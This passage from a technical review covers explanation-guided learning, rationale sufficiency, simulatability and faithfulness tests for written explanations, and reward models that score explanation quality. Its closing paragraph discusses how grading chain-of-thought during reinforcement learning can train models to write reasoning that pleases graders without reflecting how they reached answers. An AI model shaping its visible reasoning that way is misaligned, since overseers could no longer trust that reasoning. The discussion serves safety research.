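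All of these results are for in-distribution data. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two select-then-predict models, including FRESH, on reviews from unfamiliar sources and found that they classified about as well as models trained on full texts. Restricting a predictor to selected words therefore needn't harm generalisation, though it didn't clearly improve it.

### Three tests on unfamiliar text

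*ER-Test* concentrates on generalisation and proposes three kinds of test:

- **Unseen datasets.** A classifier trained on sentences from film reviews has to classify restaurant reviews, for example, without further training.
- **Contrast sets.** Researchers edit real test items to change their meaning, for example from "big dog" to "small dog" or from "one dog" to "three dogs". The score, called consistency, is the share of items for which the model gets the original and every edited version right.
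- **Functional tests.** Researchers generate items from templates to check one ability at a time. To give an invented example, a model that classifies "The flight to Boston was awful" as negative should do the same when Boston becomes Denver. The tests cover vocabulary, robustness to typos and punctuation, logic such as negation, and names, places and numbers.

The main experiments cover two tasks and six datasets. For sentiment, the team trained models on film-review sentences from SST and used Amazon, Yelp and the full-length Movie Reviews as unseen datasets. For inference between sentences, they trained on e-SNLI and used MNLI as the unseen dataset. They guided one of three types of explanation (input × gradient, final-layer attention or UNIREX, a learned extractor) with one of six explanation losses, which gives 18 versions of BigBird-Base per task. They trained each version three times.

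Most of these losses push the score of every highlighted word towards 1 and of every other word towards 0. The order loss only requires highlighted words to rank above the others:

$$L_{\text{order}}=\sum_{i\in H}\left(\min\left(\frac{s_i}{\max_{j\notin H}s_j}-1,\;0\right)\right)^2$$

where *H* is the set of highlighted words and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for word *i*. If a highlighted word scores 0.3 and the highest other word scores 0.6, the loss for that word is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Once the highlighted word reaches 0.6, its loss is zero.

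The table gives accuracy for sentiment and F1 for inference, in percent. MAE is the mean absolute error between the scores and the human rationale, and BCE is binary cross-entropy.

| Version | SST (seen) | Amazon | Yelp | Movie Reviews | e-SNLI (seen) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No EGL | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention, MAE | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
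| Input × gradient, MAE | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input × gradient, order | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| UNIREX, BCE | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

On SST, all 18 versions scored between 93.8% and 94.9%, but on the full-length reviews they ranged from 75% to 97%. In-distribution scores were again a poor guide to which versions would fail. The best loss also depends on the task. The order loss with input × gradient was the best version on MNLI but did worse than training without EGL on all three unseen review datasets.

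*ER-Test* concludes that EGL has little effect in distribution but can bring large gains on shifted data. The first claim holds for SST but less well for e-SNLI, where the order loss gained 2.9 points. Judging by the published means and spreads, this gain would probably pass the study's own significance test, although the text reports no significant in-distribution gains. The e-SNLI baseline also looks weak, since its F1 is 13 points below the 89.7% accuracy that Carton and colleagues report for BERT on that dataset. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but a gap that large suggests that almost any additional training signal could have helped.

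The gain on full-length reviews with attention and MAE, from 89.8% to 96.2%, is also uncertain. The baseline's standard deviation on that dataset was 6.8 points over three runs, so one bad run could account for much of the difference. Ferreira and colleagues used 15 seeds instead of three and found a gain of only about two F1 points.

Results on contrast sets were mixed. On edited film reviews from IMDb, attention with MAE raised consistency from 73.9% to 81.3%. Accuracy also rose, from 88.4% to 91.5% on the original reviews and from 85.1% to 89.4% on the edited ones. If mistakes on the two were independent, consistency would be expected to rise from 75% to 82% from these accuracies alone. The gain in consistency therefore adds little to the finding that the model had become better at classifying IMDb reviews in general. For inference, the order loss with input × gradient raised accuracy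 on edited items from 43.7% to 52.8%, while consistency fell from 16.8% to 16.2%. The model got more single items right but no more complete sets, so this result gives no sign that it had learned the distinctions the edits were meant to test.

On the functional tests, guiding input × gradient lowered the average failure rate for both tasks, but the gains were uneven. When an edit turned a negative statement into a positive one, the sentiment model failed 60% of the time without EGL, 37% with MAE and 63% with BCE. On items with a negated first sentence, the inference model failed 99.9% of the time without EGL and at least 91.7% with it. The averages are hard to interpret because *ER-Test* rescales failure rates before combining them. Failures on names, places and numbers were below 4% for every sentiment version that guided input × gradient, yet this category counts as much as logic in the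 average.

### What the highlights contributed

*ER-Test* has no version with random highlights, so its gains could come partly from the extra loss itself. In another experiment, it replaced the human rationales with a list of about 170,000 words and phrases from two sentiment dictionaries, and highlighted any that appeared in a sentence. With input × gradient and MAE, accuracy on unseen reviews was about the same as with human rationales (95.8% against 95.5% on full-length reviews), and consistency on IMDb was slightly higher. These gains therefore didn't require annotators to judge individual sentences. But sentiment words are informative, so the result doesn't show that arbitrary words would work. On the functional tests, the dictionary versions mostly did worse than models trained without EGL.

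Accuracy on full-length reviews did not rise steadily with the amount of annotation. It was 92.4% with rationales for a random 5% of the training sentences, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them. If the model learned steadily from the content of the rationales, more of them should help, so three runs per setting were probably too few to measure the trend.

The same caution applies to a claim about annotation time. Annotators needed about 110 seconds to highlight the reasons for a known label and 141 seconds to label a new sentence. The study estimates that half an hour of highlighting improved performance about as much as 24 hours of labelling. But annotators can highlight only about 16 sentences in half an hour, and the training set has 1,000. Improvements with so few highlights may be due more to random variation, or to the extra loss term, than to what the annotators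 marked.

A smaller experiment on hate speech tested reliance more directly. Classifiers often treat words such as "Muslim" or "gay" as signs of hate speech, so the team labeled group identifiers as unimportant and every other word as important. They measured bias by taking the gap between the false-positive rate for posts mentioning each group and the overall rate, then summing the gaps. Four of the five losses increased this bias on all three datasets, although the training was meant to stop the model from using the identifiers. On the training domain, mean squared error raised it from 1.11 to 2.18, and only the order loss reduced it, to 0.56. One possible reason is that the other losses also push words like "the" towards maximum importance, which no sensible classifier would give them, while the order loss only requires the identifiers to rank last.

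### When a rationale is enough for a model

Carton and colleagues looked for a way to predict when rationales will help. They trained BERT on full texts, then tested it on texts with every word outside the human rationale deleted. They call its accuracy on these shortened texts sufficiency-accuracy, which is the text equivalent of RRR-Sufficiency.

| Accuracy (%) | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
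| BERT, full text | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| BERT, human rationale only | 73.9 | 89.4 | 73.9 |
| Extractor trained to match rationales | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Best new version | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

On MultiRC, the rationale helped by removing distracting sentences. In the story about Susan, a model that chose its own words left out the number of friends and answered wrongly, but answered correctly when given only the human rationale. On e-SNLI, accuracy was much lower with the rationale alone than with the full text. After the team also trained BERT on rationales, accuracy from the rationale alone rose to nearly 100% on e-SNLI, probably because of a leak. The annotators had followed different highlighting instructions for different labels, so a model could infer the label from the pattern of highlights.

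Even on MultiRC, about a quarter of the rationales led BERT to the wrong answer. With the full text, it would have answered 27% of those items correctly. A rationale that is enough for a person can fail a model because the person fills in what the annotator left out. For example, one FEVER claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The human rationale omits the sentence that makes the claim easiest to refute, which says that the company has belonged to the Wanda Group since 2016. The best new model selected that sentence but still answered that the text supported the claim. It apparently didn't infer that a subsidiary of one group is unlikely to belong to another.

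Missing words did more damage than extra ones. The rationale kept its advantage over the full MultiRC text until about 40% of its words were gone, whereas adding the same number of irrelevant words had a much smaller effect. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the model needed more than 90% of the rationale. Carton and colleagues therefore changed the explanation loss to penalise omissions more heavily:

$$L=L_p(y,\hat y)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda\alpha_i)\,L_p(\alpha_i,\hat\alpha_i)$$

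Here *L*<sub>p</sub> is cross-entropy, *y* and *ŷ* are the correct and predicted labels, and *n* is the number of words. The value α<sub>i</sub> is 1 if a person highlighted word *i* and 0 otherwise, and α̂<sub>i</sub> is the extractor's prediction. With λ = 4, missing a highlighted word is penalized five times as heavily as wrongly selecting another word. They also tried selecting whole sentences, and tagging the selected words instead of hiding the rest. The best MultiRC version used all three changes. It found 78% of the highlighted words, compared with 53% for the plain loss, and its precision was slightly higher.

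The gains were 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, and only the first two were significant. They were roughly in line with how much the rationales had helped BERT as input. Still, the best version was chosen from 72 candidates (36 for e-SNLI), which favours it over the single BERT baseline. The tags also weaken the highlights as an explanation, because the predictor can now use any word in the text. Training only on rationales from which BERT could answer correctly had no clear effect on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, possibly because it left too few rationales to learn from.

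These results suggest that leaving out a relevant word can be worse than highlighting too much in text, whereas the main worry in images is usually highlighting too much background. A photograph of a dog usually still shows a dog after a small patch of fur is removed, but removing "not" from a sentence reverses its meaning. Marking every relevant word is also difficult when the evidence is spread out. Carton and colleagues expect sentiment rationales to contain redundant evidence for this reason, but none of their three datasets includes a sentiment task. If an annotator stops after marking three negative phrases in a film review, a strict explanation loss penalises the model for using a fourth.

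Testing is also harder in text. Kamp and colleagues point out that removing words often leaves incomplete, ungrammatical sentences, and models may react to these irregularly. Evaluators can replace the words with a neutral mask token instead of deleting them, but studies disagree on whether this matters. In Carton and colleagues' experiments, masking gave lower accuracy than deletion on all three datasets until they also trained BERT on rationales. Kamp and colleagues found similar scores with both methods.

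### Newer language models

Kamp and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, covering BERT, its newer relative ModernBERT, and two small text generators, Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M. They fine-tuned each model three times on six datasets, including e-SNLI, SST and a set of sentences labelled by whether they contain an argument. For EGL, they added a loss that pulled attention towards the rationale. Training with rationales sometimes helped on unfamiliar topics, particularly for BERT, but the benefit wasn't consistent across models or tasks.

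Kamp and colleagues also tested whether rationales help training most when they are sufficient on their own, and found no support for this. Their result conflicts with the pattern in Carton and colleagues' three datasets. The studies' measures differ, since Kamp and colleagues use the change in the model's confidence instead of its accuracy on the rationale, but three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule in any case.

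Whether a rationale is sufficient also depends on the model. For one SST sentence, the highlighted words "the greatest family-oriented" gave a higher probability of positive sentiment than the whole sentence did. Given only the rationale, BERT was on average less confident in the correct label, while ModernBERT was generally more confident. Evaluators therefore can't measure how useful human rationales are for one model and assume the result holds for every other model.

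All four models have between 110 and 160 million parameters, and the other comparisons in this section also use small models, mostly BERT-style encoders. Kamp and colleagues cite work on larger models. Xie and colleagues (2024) regularised the attention of Llama-2-7b, among other models, to improve sufficiency and similar scores, and their method did better than other forms of guidance. Two further studies improved the answers of instruction-tuned models such as Mistral-7B by adding explanations from attribution methods to the prompt. Neither approach tests whether human highlights improve a large model's generalisation. The gains in *ER-Test* and in Carton and colleagues' work are therefore weak evidence of how human highlights would affect a model with billions of parameters, which may already find the relevant words without help.

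## Judging written explanations and chains of thought

Large language models can also explain an answer in sentences. Given "The dog is asleep on the sofa" and "The dog is running in the park", a model may answer "contradiction" and write "A dog cannot run while it is asleep." This explanation draws on knowledge about dogs that neither input sentence contains, so an evaluator can't represent it as a heat map over the input. IoU and comprehensiveness don't apply directly, because they require a set of highlighted features.

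A written explanation is itself an output of the model, and the computation that produced it may differ from the one that produced the answer. Grad-CAM, by contrast, computes its map from the network's internal values with a fixed formula. If the model writes an explanation after answering, the explanation can't have influenced the answer. In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning before answering, so the answer can depend on that reasoning but doesn't have to. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models often ignored their own written reasoning.

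### Reference explanations and ratings

The simplest measure compares the model's explanation with one that a person wrote for the same item. One version uses the F1 score for masks, with words in place of pixels. If the human explanation is "A dog cannot run while it is asleep", then "A dog can run while it is asleep" shares seven of its eight words and has an F1 of 0.88, although it claims the opposite. "Sleeping animals stay still" is a good explanation but has an F1 of zero. Measures that compare meanings instead of words should handle such cases better, but they still only test plausibility.

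Alternatively, people or a language model can rate the explanation. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues used a language model as the judge. They gave it an image, the possible classes, and another model's answer and explanation. The judge scored nine qualities from 1 to 5, including whether the explanation names features that separate the predicted class from the others. If the choice is between a daisy and a sunflower, "it has petals" should score low because both flowers have them, while "it has white petals" should score high.

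Three researchers rated 192 of the same trials, and the judge's scores had a rank correlation above 0.60 with their average ratings on six of the nine qualities. This agreement is decent enough to make the judge a reasonable substitute for human raters, but both human and judge scores are evidence only of plausibility.

### Predicting the answer from the explanation

A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer, called the simulator, can predict its outputs. The simulator can be a person or another model, and has to predict the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. If the explanation about the sleeping dog helps the simulator predict "contradiction", it has made the model more simulatable.

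The reader may have guessed "contradiction" from the two input sentences, however, and the text "The answer is contradiction" would have helped just as much. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) corrects for both problems. It measures how much the explanation improves the simulator's predictions over the input alone, and it separates explanations that leak the answer, meaning that the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation without the input. The score is the plain average of the two groups:

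$$\text{LAS}=\frac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_{\text{leaking}}+\Delta_{\text{not leaking}}\big),\qquad \Delta_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\Big)$$

where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of items in group *g*, and 𝟙 is 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the model's answer *ŷ* from the information after the bar (the input *x*, with or without the explanation *ê*). Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. They raise the simulator's accuracy from 60% to 95%, and the other 20 raise it from 60% to 65%. The uncorrected gain is 29 points, while the corrected one is (35 + 5)/2 = 20 points.

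*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that the correction can fail when most explanations leak. If 98 out of 100 explanations leaked, the other two would determine half of the score. The 2020 paper also acknowledges that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad. A good reason often implies the answer, as the sentence about the sleeping dog nearly does.

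*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, avoids leakage differently. The simulator is a language model that receives a set of questions, each with the tested model's probability of answering "yes" and an explanation. It then predicts the probability for new questions without seeing their explanations, so the earlier explanations can help only if they reveal how the model behaves in general.

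This design is also closer to a test of faithfulness. Suppose the leaf classifier that relied on the agar wrote "The leaf has dark spots" about every disc it called infected. Anyone who read these explanations could predict its answers perfectly. But a reader who applied the rule "spots mean infected" to new discs would often predict the classifier's answers incorrectly, because it also recognised infected discs without visible symptoms.

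### Changing the input

In a counterfactual test, the evaluator edits the input and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions the edit. Suppose a model classifies a hotel review as positive, but switches to negative when the evaluator adds "on a Tuesday". If the new explanation mentions only the slow service, it has left out something that changed the answer. The test needs no human explanation and no access to the network's internals. It resembles a planted-cue test, but evaluates the explanation instead of the model.

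Evaluators need to compare how often explanations mention the added words when the answer changes and when it doesn't. Suppose 20 of 100 such edits change the answer, and the explanation mentions the added words in 8 of those 20 cases. If it also mentions them in 32 of the 80 cases where the answer stayed the same, the rate is 40% either way. The mentions are then unrelated to influence, and the 8 apparent successes are not evidence of faithfulness. A good result also applies only to the kinds of edit the evaluator tried.

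Some tests edit the explanation instead of the input. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that minimally rewrites the model's explanation to support a different answer, then gives the model the original question again with the rewritten explanation as context. If the model switches to the other answer, its original explanation counts as faithful. This seems to measure how easily text in the prompt can sway the model. A model that correctly ignores a rewritten explanation claiming that dogs run in their sleep would fail, however accurate its original explanation was.

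### Explanations as examples in a prompt

Dhaini and colleagues mainly asked whether explanations help a model answer new questions. They tested this only by prompting, without changing the models' weights. Each prompt contained six solved examples, except the chain-of-thought prompts, which contained none. The examples were chosen from questions the model had got wrong when prompted without examples. The explanations came from people, from the tested model itself, or from GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini. The table shows percent accuracy with randomly selected examples, averaged over four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B).

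| Task | Examples without explanations | Chain of thought | Model's own explanations | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 79.1 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 59.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| Recognising sarcasm | 58.7 | 75.2 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1 | 80.6 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
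| Causal judgement | 61.9 | 64.8 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 72.4 | 80.9 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often improve accuracy on the first five tasks, especially explanations from another language model. The large gains are all on sarcasm and logic. Asking for a chain of thought without giving any examples produced more than half of o3-mini's gain on both tasks, so part of the benefit may come from the model writing out its reasoning. Human explanations, available for two tasks, did about as well as no explanations on e-SNLI and slightly worse on ECQA.

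As a control, they swapped explanations between examples of the same task and compared the accuracy with that from matching explanations that had scored well on a measure of faithfulness. On e-SNLI, swapping the human explanations lowered accuracy by 10.6 points to about 66%, below the accuracy with no explanations, so the content clearly mattered there. On ECQA, swapping them made no difference. On sarcasm, swapping o3-mini's explanations lowered accuracy by 6.1 points to about 76%, still far above the 58.7% without explanations. Most of that gain therefore didn't depend on matching each explanation to its example, although even a mismatched explanation may show the model how to approach the task.

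They also tested whether more faithful explanations are more useful, using two measures of faithfulness. One is the rewriting test described above. The other averages three scores, which check whether questions generated from the explanation can be answered from it, whether rewriting the explanation changes the answer, and whether the model detects that information is missing after the keywords it chose are removed from the input. Only the third score involves editing the input.

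The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations. Dhaini and colleagues rightly warn against treating either measure as the truth, but some of the disagreement comes from how they compared the two. They counted only the top quarter of scores on the averaged measure as faithful. If the rewriting test passed three quarters of the explanations, the measures would have to disagree on at least half of all explanations, even if both ranked them in the same order.

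Selecting the model's own explanations by faithfulness raised average accuracy by about one point over random selection with either measure. This average depends heavily on school maths, where Llama-70B gained 35 or 37 points, depending on the measure. With random selection, its accuracy there was 55%, compared with 82% for the much smaller Llama-8B, so the random prompts probably caused some unusual failure. On the other five tasks, selecting by the averaged measure lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Selecting by the rewriting test raised it by 1.1 points, but choosing the *least* faithful explanations by the same test raised it by 2.8.

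It is also unclear what faithfulness means in this experiment. The model had got every example wrong, and the researchers then had it write an explanation for the correct label. Such an explanation can be useful, but it can't describe how the model reached its original answer.

### Asking for explanations along with the answer

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues studied the opposite direction, in which the model has to produce an explanation itself. This is also a prompting study. Four multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, saw one or five labelled pictures of each of two to four classes and then had to classify a new picture. The classes were everyday objects, textures, flowers and pet breeds. The researchers compared five prompts, which asked for:

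- the label alone
- the label and a short explanation in ordinary language
- the label and a list of visible features
- the label, the features and if-then rules that connect them to the classes
- the label and a set of axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining classes

Mean accuracy fell at every step, from 93.8% with the label alone to 90.1% with the axioms. The researchers conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone. The results for the single models give a more specific picture:

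| Model | Label alone | Ordinary language | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 97.2 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.4 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 95.1 | 92.7 | 83.0 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 88.5 | 90.3 | 88.9 |
| Mean | 93.8 | 93.6 | 90.1 |

Qwen accounts for most of the drop. Without it, the mean falls only from 93.3% to 92.5%, and the standard errors for single models are 1 to 2 points. Explaining in ordinary language lowered accuracy by almost nothing on average. There is good evidence that one small model does badly when it has to write axioms, but only weak evidence that explaining in general lowers accuracy.

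The axioms were also poor explanations. The judge gave them 4.9 out of 5 for conciseness but only 2.3 for covering the important things in the image, where the other formats scored 3.6 or more. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that the models reproduced the form of a logical derivation without including relevant visual details.

Across formats, explanations that named distinguishing features tended to come with correct answers, with rank correlations of 0.21 to 0.35. This doesn't show that better explanations led to correct answers, because an easy picture makes both the answer and the explanation easier. The judge also saw the image and the predicted label, so it may have marked down explanations when it recognised that the answer was wrong.

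A prompting result like this can show that a particular model, with its current weights, loses accuracy when it has to produce a particular kind of explanation, but not that training on explanations would have the same effect. Training could teach the model the format, and a model trained with explanations can still give only the label when users don't need more. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suspect that the models struggled because their instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, hadn't prepared them to combine classification with formal logic. If so, further training should reduce the loss of accuracy, but they didn't test this. Similarly, Dhaini and colleagues' gains depend on having the examples in the prompt, so they don't show that fine-tuning on the same explanations would help.

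### Training on explanations and rewarding their quality

Training studies also need to measure accuracy and faithfulness separately. *Regularization Through Reasoning*, for example, found that written explanations improved task performance, but this is not evidence that a model's own explanations become more faithful.

*Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) rewarded the quality of the explanation itself. The researchers trained a reward model to score explanations for pairs of sentences, then used its scores to train GPT-2 medium, a small text generator. For every pair, they collected five explanations at different quality levels, from "gold" down to "nonsense". A person had written the gold explanation for e-SNLI, and the other four came from templates. The "poor" explanation deliberately gave the wrong label.

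The reward model can learn to predict each explanation's score separately, by minimising the squared error, or learn how the five compare. ListNet, the ranking loss that worked best, turns both the target scores *y*<sub>i</sub> and the model's scores *f*<sub>i</sub> into shares that add up to 1, and penalises the difference:

$$L_{\text{ListNet}}=-\sum_i P_y(i)\log P_f(i),\qquad P_y(i)=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}},\quad P_f(i)=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

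If two explanations have targets of 0.9 and 0.1, their target shares are 0.69 and 0.31. A model that scores both at 0.5 gives them equal shares, so the loss pushes the scores apart. In one example from the paper, the squared-error model scored the human explanation 0.51 and a sentence about penguin migration 0.48, while the ListNet model scored them 0.91 and 0.13.

Bailleux and colleagues argue that nearly equal rewards give reinforcement learning too weak a signal. With ListNet rewards, GPT-2's training converged in 1,000 steps, and its explanations had a mean quality of 4.1 out of 5, with errors in 9%. With squared-error rewards, training never converged, mean quality was 2.9, and 34% of explanations had errors. Multiplying every reward by a constant would widen a narrow range, so the rank correlation with the target scores is more informative. With a DeBERTa reward model, this correlation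 was 0.80 for ListNet and 0.51 for squared error. These comparisons need checking because, for squared error and two other ranking losses, the paper reports the same results with DeBERTa as with RoBERTa, a different network.

The definition of quality is a bigger problem. The target score starts as a random number within a range for each level, and a fixed set of rules then adjusts it. An explanation gains 0.05 for naming the label, 0.03 for words such as "because" or "therefore", and 0.02 for repeating enough words from the input. A "gold" or "good" explanation loses 0.10 if it has fewer than 15 words. Naming the label is the kind of leak that leakage-adjusted simulatability corrects for. One of the "good" templates is "The premise entails the hypothesis because they convey compatible information", which fits every entailment, so it doesn't explain any particular one. The adjustments are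 small compared with the gaps between levels, but they reward explanations for looking like arguments.

The generator also receives the correct label as input, so it never has to classify the pair, and its explanation can't be faithful to a decision it didn't make. The results support the claim that ranking losses give more usable rewards, but they don't show whether the training would improve a model's answers or make its explanations of its own answers more faithful. To find out, researchers could train a classifier with these rewards, measure its accuracy on shifted data, and run counterfactual tests on its explanations of its own predictions. Training another classifier with rewards from randomly ranked explanations would help show whether the content of the ranking mattered.

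Rewarding a model for how its written reasoning looks can make that reasoning less informative, because training then favours text that the grader scores highly, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines state that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. But graders did have access to the chain of thought in some of the training of OpenAI's recent models, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts.
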